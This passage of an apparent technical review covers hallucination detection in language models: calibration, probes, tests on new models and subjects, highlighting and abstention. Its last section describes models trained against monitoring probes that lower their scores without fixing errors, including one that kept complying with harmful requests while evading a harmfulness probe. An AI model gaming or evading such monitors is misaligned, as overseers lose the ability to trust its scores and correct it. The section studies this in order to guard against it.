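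Results for factual claims are mixed. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split answers into claims, calibrated a score for each, and used the average or minimum as the score for the whole answer. On trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, this gave a calibration error of 0.006, against 0.096 for temperature scaling of a whole-answer score. But the claim-based scores were less informative, with a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165) and a worse AUC (0.62 against 0.77). For Llama-3.1-8B, the claim method's calibration error was 0.200, against 0.013 for Platt scaling of the whole-answer score.

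The method did worst on questions built around common misconceptions, where its calibration error for GPT-4o rose to 0.412. GPT-4o was confident in false claims, and the claim scores reflected that confidence. The paper also reports a calibration error of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.307 for one rival method. These figures need checking, because calibrated scores can't have a Brier score much above 0.25.

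Training a model to state its confidence has produced stronger results for sentences. *LOVEC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to make Llama-3-8B add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. The reward is based on cross-entropy without class weights, so it is highest when the score matches the model's actual estimate. On fixed answers about people, from a dataset not used in training, the Brier score was 0.085, compared with 0.209 for direct prompting of the original model, and calibration error was 0.042, compared with 0.241. Supervised training on the same kind of scores reached only 0.166 and 0.258. Averaging the sentence scores gave similar results for whole passages, as expected. The reference labels were also graded from 0 to 10, so a score of 8 can mean that a sentence is mostly accurate, not that it has an 80% chance of being entirely correct. *Think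 Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim and uses these scores to decide which claims to keep.

A single Platt curve may also be too simple for varied material. Lin and colleagues grouped similar code revisions and fitted a separate curve to each group, which helped most with revisions responding to reviewers' comments. Their reported results use the best settings from a search over the grouping method, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. Koohestani, Sergeyuk and colleagues studied over 24 million interactions in programming tools in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* They found that one general curve did not consistently make confidence more useful for predicting whether developers would accept a suggestion. Curves fitted to individual developers could help when there was enough data on each. However, acceptance is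 not the same as correctness, and some of the variation between developers probably reflects their habits rather than errors in the code.

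## Testing on new models and subjects, and using the scores

An estimator that does well on text like its training data may do much worse on another model's answers or on a different subject. Developers should measure that drop in performance before anyone relies on the scores.

### A test plan

According to *OpenHalDet* (2026), researchers have tested most detectors on only a few datasets from a narrow range of subjects, and under inconsistent settings. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets through one shared program. A project with a single estimator can follow a smaller plan:

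1. Leave at least one whole model and one whole subject out of the training data, and test on them.
2. Include answers without errors, and report the results for them separately.
3. Report average precision as well as AUC.
4. Fix the threshold before testing.
5. Match the test set's error rate to the rate expected in use.

Detectors need to be tested on error-free answers too, because a test on faulty answers alone can hide false alarms. Min and colleagues merged detectors by combining the weights of models trained separately on different material. They tested three merged detectors on Math-500 solutions written by Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. All three had an F1 of 33% to 34% on faulty solutions, but they wrongly flagged 39%, 44% and 73% of the tokens in error-free ones.

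Average precision matters most when errors are rare. The small network that Gupta and Buscaldi trained on SmolLM2's hidden states had a higher AUC for the first tokens of false spans than for later ones, but its average precision was lower, at 0.33 against 0.46. First tokens make up only 2.4% of the text, so a detector that caught all of them at a 10% false-alarm rate would be right about only 20% of the tokens it flagged. But the score for first tokens is 14 times the base rate, which is what chance would give, while the score for later tokens is less than twice theirs.

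A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another, even if the scores still rank answers well. One of the classifiers that Fonseca and colleagues trained on routing signals had an F1 of zero on RealTime QA for both language models they studied. They attribute this to an unstable threshold, not to a lack of signal. Another classifier had the best AUC of its group, but its F1 fell sharply on Gemma's answers.

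The error rate can also change with the set-up. In Fonseca and colleagues' data, 85% of Gemma-4-26B's answers contained an error when its prompt included no evidence, compared with 13% when it did. Suppose a detector catches 70% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. Its flags would be right 98% of the time without the evidence, but only 52% of the time with it.

A new dataset may also define errors differently. *Mycelium* (2026) compares benchmarks by their text sources, the kinds of error they label and the units they score, and argues that these choices make scores hard to compare between benchmarks. A detector trained to detect false facts might score poorly on RAGTruth simply because RAGTruth's annotators marked true statements that the source did not support. *Mycelium* also finds that where annotators draw span boundaries can change results substantially, and proposes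 an additional measure based on whether one span contains the other.

### Other models' text

Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with adapters on each of five models, using that model's own answers, and tested every probe on the other models' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC for a probe tested on its own model's answers. Probes on larger models did better on every model's answers, though they also had more trainable parameters. All the probes did better on answers from smaller models. A large model may state correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, which makes those facts hard for the smaller model's probe to distinguish from fabrications.

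Min and colleagues trained TokenHD-8B on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. It worked well on math solutions by Claude-3.5-Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B, but on Math-500 its F1 was 41% for Gemini-2.0-Flash's solutions, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini's. Adding Gemini's solutions and programs written by both models to the training data raised the F1 for Gemini only to 42%, so unfamiliar style is unlikely to be the main problem. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to find, or the reference labels for them may be less reliable.

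Gupta and Buscaldi ran one model's answers through a second model and trained classifiers on the second model's hidden states, to test whether these could be better for detecting errors than the first model's own. For detecting the first tokens of false spans in SmolLM2's answers, average precision was 0.36 with SmolLM2's own hidden states and 0.47 with those of Gemma 2, a slightly larger and more capable model.

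To check whether the gain came only from using a better model, they also ran SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters, on answers by Mistral-7B. SmolLM2 did better than Mistral itself with three of the five classifiers and worse with the other two. Its best average precision was 0.242, against Mistral's 0.221. The test text contained only 57 first tokens and each figure comes from one training run, so this result is best treated as a tie. Even a tie means that a small open model may be able to check text from a model whose hidden states are unavailable.

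The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether an outside reader loses accuracy. Obeso and colleagues tested each probe on text by a model that was absent from its training data. Gupta and Buscaldi trained the outside reader on answers by the same model that wrote the test answers. An outside reader may therefore lose little or nothing if it was trained on text by the model it reads, and a few hundredths of AUC if it was not. The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because Obeso and colleagues measured entity AUC, while Gupta and Buscaldi measured average precision on first tokens.

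### Other subjects

Estimators usually lose more performance on a new subject than on text from a new model. The probes of Obeso and colleagues are a partial exception. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions kept out of training, the adapter probes had AUCs of 0.90 and 0.91 for the two Llama models, the same as on LongFact. The AUCs of perplexity and token entropy fell to between 0.64 and 0.67. But medicine was among the training topics and the same pipeline labelled both datasets, so this tests a new kind of question more than a new subject.

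Mathematics is a harder test because the probes were trained only on entities in factual text. On Llama-3.3-70B's solutions, the linear probe distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.86, the adapter probe with 0.88, and semantic entropy with 0.79. The highest token score in a solution tends to rise with length, so length could explain part of this result if wrong solutions were longer.

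TokenHD-8B, by contrast, was trained on mathematics and tested on code. Its F1 barely changed on science and finance problems, whose solutions also consist of prose and calculations, but dropped on programs. Min and colleagues then trained a new version on both mathematics and code. The table shows F1 on faulty responses by GPT-4o-mini and, in brackets, the share of tokens left unflagged in error-free responses.

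| Test set | Trained on mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 65% (99%) | 65% (99%) |
| Code-Elo | 49% (99%) | 74% (95%) |
| LiveCodeBench-Lite | 41% (99%) | 70% (94%) |

Training on code closed the gap without harming the results in mathematics. Some of the gain in F1 may come from flagging more text, since the new version produces about five times as many false alarms in correct programs. A lower threshold might have recovered part of the gap without new training data. Merging separate detectors for mathematics and code took fewer resources than retraining and brought F1 on the two code sets to between 63% and 68%, but it cut the Math-500 score to 50% or less.

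Gros and Devanbu trained their code probes on three datasets and tested them on the held-out fourth. The table compares the probes and repeated sampling by line-level Brier skill score after Platt scaling. The small probe takes GPT-4o's programs as input, and the large probe takes those of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

| Test dataset | GPT-4o, small probe | GPT-4o, repeated sampling | Qwen, large probe | Qwen, repeated sampling |
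|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RepoCod (GitHub projects) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| All four mixed, none held out | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Both probes lose more than half of their skill on most held-out datasets. Part of the drop arises because their scores on the mixture were inflated, but the probes also rank lines less well within each dataset. On RepoCod, the large probe's AUC was 0.57, compared with 0.83 on the mixture. RepoCod's tasks come from real software projects, while the other three datasets are self-contained exercises that resemble one another.

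Even these figures overstate the probes' performance, because Platt scaling used labels from the held-out dataset. Without that scaling, the large probe's skill on RepoCod was −0.15, so a team with no labels from its own codebase would have done better to assume a constant error rate.

Repeated sampling is less affected because it learns only the two scaling parameters from labels. It was the best method on RepoCod for both models. Gros and Devanbu suggest that agreement between samples is informative there because the models' training data included so much GitHub code. In contrast, asking the model to state its confidence worked poorly on RepoCod, where its skill for GPT-4o was 0.03, compared with 0.36 on HumanEval+.

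A probe trained on code can detect errors in prose to some extent. Gros and Devanbu applied one to 1,200 answers from HaluBench, a collection of true and invented answers from several fields, and got an AUC of 0.72. The probe was overconfident until they rescaled its confidence on HaluBench labels, and its skill after rescaling was 0.07.

Losses were small in one study and large in the other because the second changed more at once and the two used different measures. Obeso and colleagues changed the model that wrote the text but kept the same questions, labeller and definition of an error. Moving from programming exercises to GitHub projects changes the questions, the length of the programs and the error rate together. Shifts in the general level of the scores also lower F1 and skill but don't affect AUC. Rescaling and testing the scores on a new subject takes at least a few hundred labels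 from that subject, and retraining a probe may take many more.

### What a reader sees

The best probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72% of the wrong entities on LongFact at a false-alarm rate of 10%. If an answer contains 30 entities and three are wrong, the probe would flag about two of the wrong ones (0.72 × 3) and about three of the correct ones (0.10 × 27). The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of errors.

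| Wrong entities out of 30 | Correct flags | False flags | Errors missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 10 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 78% |

When an answer contains three errors, a reader who looks up only the five flagged entities finds two of the errors, whereas five entities picked at random would contain half an error on average. The flags help someone who would check only a few facts anyway, but they are less useful to someone who needs the answer to be right. If the probe's misses are independent, it flags all three errors only 37% of the time, and the absence of a flag is weak evidence that an entity is correct.

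The same probe would raise at least one false flag on about 96% of entirely correct answers. Readers who see an average of three false warnings per correct answer may soon ignore them. A higher threshold reduces false flags but misses more errors. The system of Prasad and colleagues is stricter, with a recall of 56% and a precision of 85%. If 23% of the entities were wrong, as in their labelled data, its false-alarm rate was about 3%. For an answer with 30 entities, three of them wrong, it would raise on average 1.7 correct flags and 0.8 false ones.

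### Highlighting errors for people

Accurate flags help only if people act on them. Gros and Devanbu cite an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who derived token-level confidence from the changes people had made to correct generated code. Gros and Devanbu interpret the experiment as showing that developers benefit when highlights correctly mark the code likely to need repair.

The evidence from translators is less encouraging. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, recruited 42 professionals to work on English texts that a translation model had put into Italian or Dutch. Twenty-four of them edited the same 64 documents, a mixture of medical abstracts and social media posts. In each language, three translators worked under each of four conditions:

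- **No highlights.**
- **Human highlights:** words that at least two of three earlier translators had changed.
- **Trained detector:** XCOMET, a model trained on errors that people had marked.
- **Model uncertainty:** words whose probability varied most when the translation model ran ten times with parts of the network randomly switched off.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, and differences between individuals mattered much more. On medical texts, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights than they were later without them, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two-thirds were faster with highlights, by up to three times. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators slow down to check terminology when a medical term is highlighted, but can quickly fix a highlighted phrase that is merely awkward.

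Highlights also changed how much translators edited. Italian translators edited 12% to 16% of the text with highlights, against 5% without them. Dutch translators edited about a third less with highlights, and concentrated on the highlighted words. An edit to a highlighted word is therefore poor evidence that the word was wrong. To remove this effect, Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights with the edits of translators who had not seen them. In Italian, those translators had changed 18% of the text covered by human highlights, 14% of that covered by the trained detector's and 11% of that covered by the uncertainty method's. For random highlights, the figure would have been 6%. All three kinds of highlight do tend to mark problems, but a professional working without highlights would leave most of the marked text unchanged.

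The highlights helped most clearly with serious errors. The researchers had planted 13, such as reversed negations and altered numbers, and translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than translators without. These figures are imprecise because there were only 13 errors and three translators per condition. Most of the translators thought the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the highlights a distraction, and only one of those who saw the human highlights said they made the work faster.

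Better detection might not have changed that opinion, because even the human highlights were unpopular. Translators have to check every sentence against the source anyway, so highlights save them no reading. People reading a chatbot's answer might gain more, because they would check very little without highlights. *QE4PE* did not test such readers, so a project that plans to show them highlights needs its own trial, with planted errors and a group that sees no highlights.

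### Stopping before a wrong answer

A system can also act on the scores without showing them to anyone. Obeso and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that the models they tested mostly got wrong. If the probe scored any token above 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share of questions attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%.

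Counting answers makes the trade-off clearer. The table converts the results for all five models into answers per thousand questions.

| Model | Right answers, before | Right answers, after | Wrong answers, before | Wrong answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 212 | 96 | 549 | 95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 11 | 81 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 55 | 29 | 240 | 47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54 | 21 | 544 | 71 |
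| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44 | 13 | 750 | 99 |

The probe removed 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but also 46% to 71% of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider losing that many right answers too high a loss for practical use, but that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For Llama-3.3-70B, the probe removed 454 wrong answers and 116 right ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good.

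The trade-off is very different on easier questions. If the model were right 900 times in 1,000 and the probe stopped the same shares of right and wrong answers, the system would lose 491 right answers to avoid 83 wrong ones. Using the probe would then be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were at least about six times as harmful as a right one is useful. The probe would probably stop fewer right answers on easy questions, but a threshold chosen on SimpleQA should still be tested again before it is used in a general assistant.

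Stopping at the first flag makes little sense for long answers. With the 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the system would interrupt 96% of 30-entity answers that are entirely correct. It should instead reconsider the flagged entity and continue.

### Using the scores to train the model

Prasad and colleagues built a system that reconsiders flagged entities, and they trained Gemma-3-12B to do this well. The training works as follows:

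1. Two probes find the entities in an answer and score each one.
2. If an entity's error score is high, the model chooses, in a separate context, whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short response.
3. Another probe scores the response. One probe grades retractions and another grades corrections, both trained on verdicts from Gemini with web search.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic, which the original model judges.

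The complete system reduced false entities by 58%, as measured with Gemini. To achieve this, it used the probes a second time to choose the best of 32 responses to each flagged entity. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer mistakes in the first place and 13 came from the retractions and corrections. The other 35 came from the model making fewer errors in the rest of the text after the system inserted these responses into the answer.

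Much of that benefit doesn't require training, since the original model achieved a roughly 30% reduction when it had the same monitor and inserted its own corrections. The monitor's recall also limits the system. Of the false entities that the monitor caught, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

The trained model didn't achieve its 10-point reduction in errors by saying less. Its answers contained 63.4 checkable entities on average before any corrections, against 63.6 for the original model. Gemini rated the trained model's answers as better 50.9% of the time, so overall quality was about the same. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, and the trained model may have learned some of Gemini's tendencies. Having people check a sample of answers from before and after training would be a stronger test.

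### What happens to an estimator used as a reward

Training a model to lower its error score can teach it to do so without removing the errors. The risk depends partly on which model's hidden states the probe reads. Prasad and colleagues ran their reward probes on an unchanged copy of the original model as it processed the new responses, so the model in training could affect the score only through the text it wrote, not by changing its own hidden states. It could still have learned wording that misled the probes, but the researchers saw no sign of this. After training, using the probes to select responses worked equally well with the original model's hidden states and the trained model's. That comparison used one training run, and the researchers warn that with longer training the model might learn to evade the probes.

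*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested the riskier arrangement, in which the probe reads the hidden states of the model being trained. Its probes detect harmful or dishonest text, not factual mistakes. In the harmfulness experiments with a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero but the model kept complying with harmful requests. Training had moved the model's hidden states across the probe's boundary but had changed its behaviour much less.

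Refitting the probe after every update worked much better. The researchers ran the same labelled texts through the updated model each time and adjusted the probe to the new hidden states. Qwen3-14B's score on a test of honesty under pressure then rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of linear probes. The test counts an answer as dishonest if it contradicts the model's stated belief, so a factual error that matches that belief does not count.

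A new linear probe could still detect dishonesty after the model was trained, with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as before. The trained model's hidden states therefore still distinguish honest from dishonest text. But the test texts came from the original labelled collection, not from the trained model, so the result doesn't show that a probe would catch the lies the trained model still tells.

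An estimator's recall and precision can fall even if the model never learns to evade it. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the estimator catches 72 of them. If training removes half of the errors that the estimator catches and none of the others, 64 errors remain, of which the estimator catches 36. Recall falls from 72% to 56%, although the estimator and its response to any particular error have not changed. Precision also falls, because there are fewer errors to find and just as many chances of a false alarm.

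A project that uses an estimator as a reward needs new labels on the trained model's answers, from people or from a labeller not used in the training. It should also score those answers with a second estimator that was kept out of the training. If the first estimator's scores improve but the second estimator's scores and the new labels do not, the model is learning to raise the first estimator's scores instead of making fewer mistakes.
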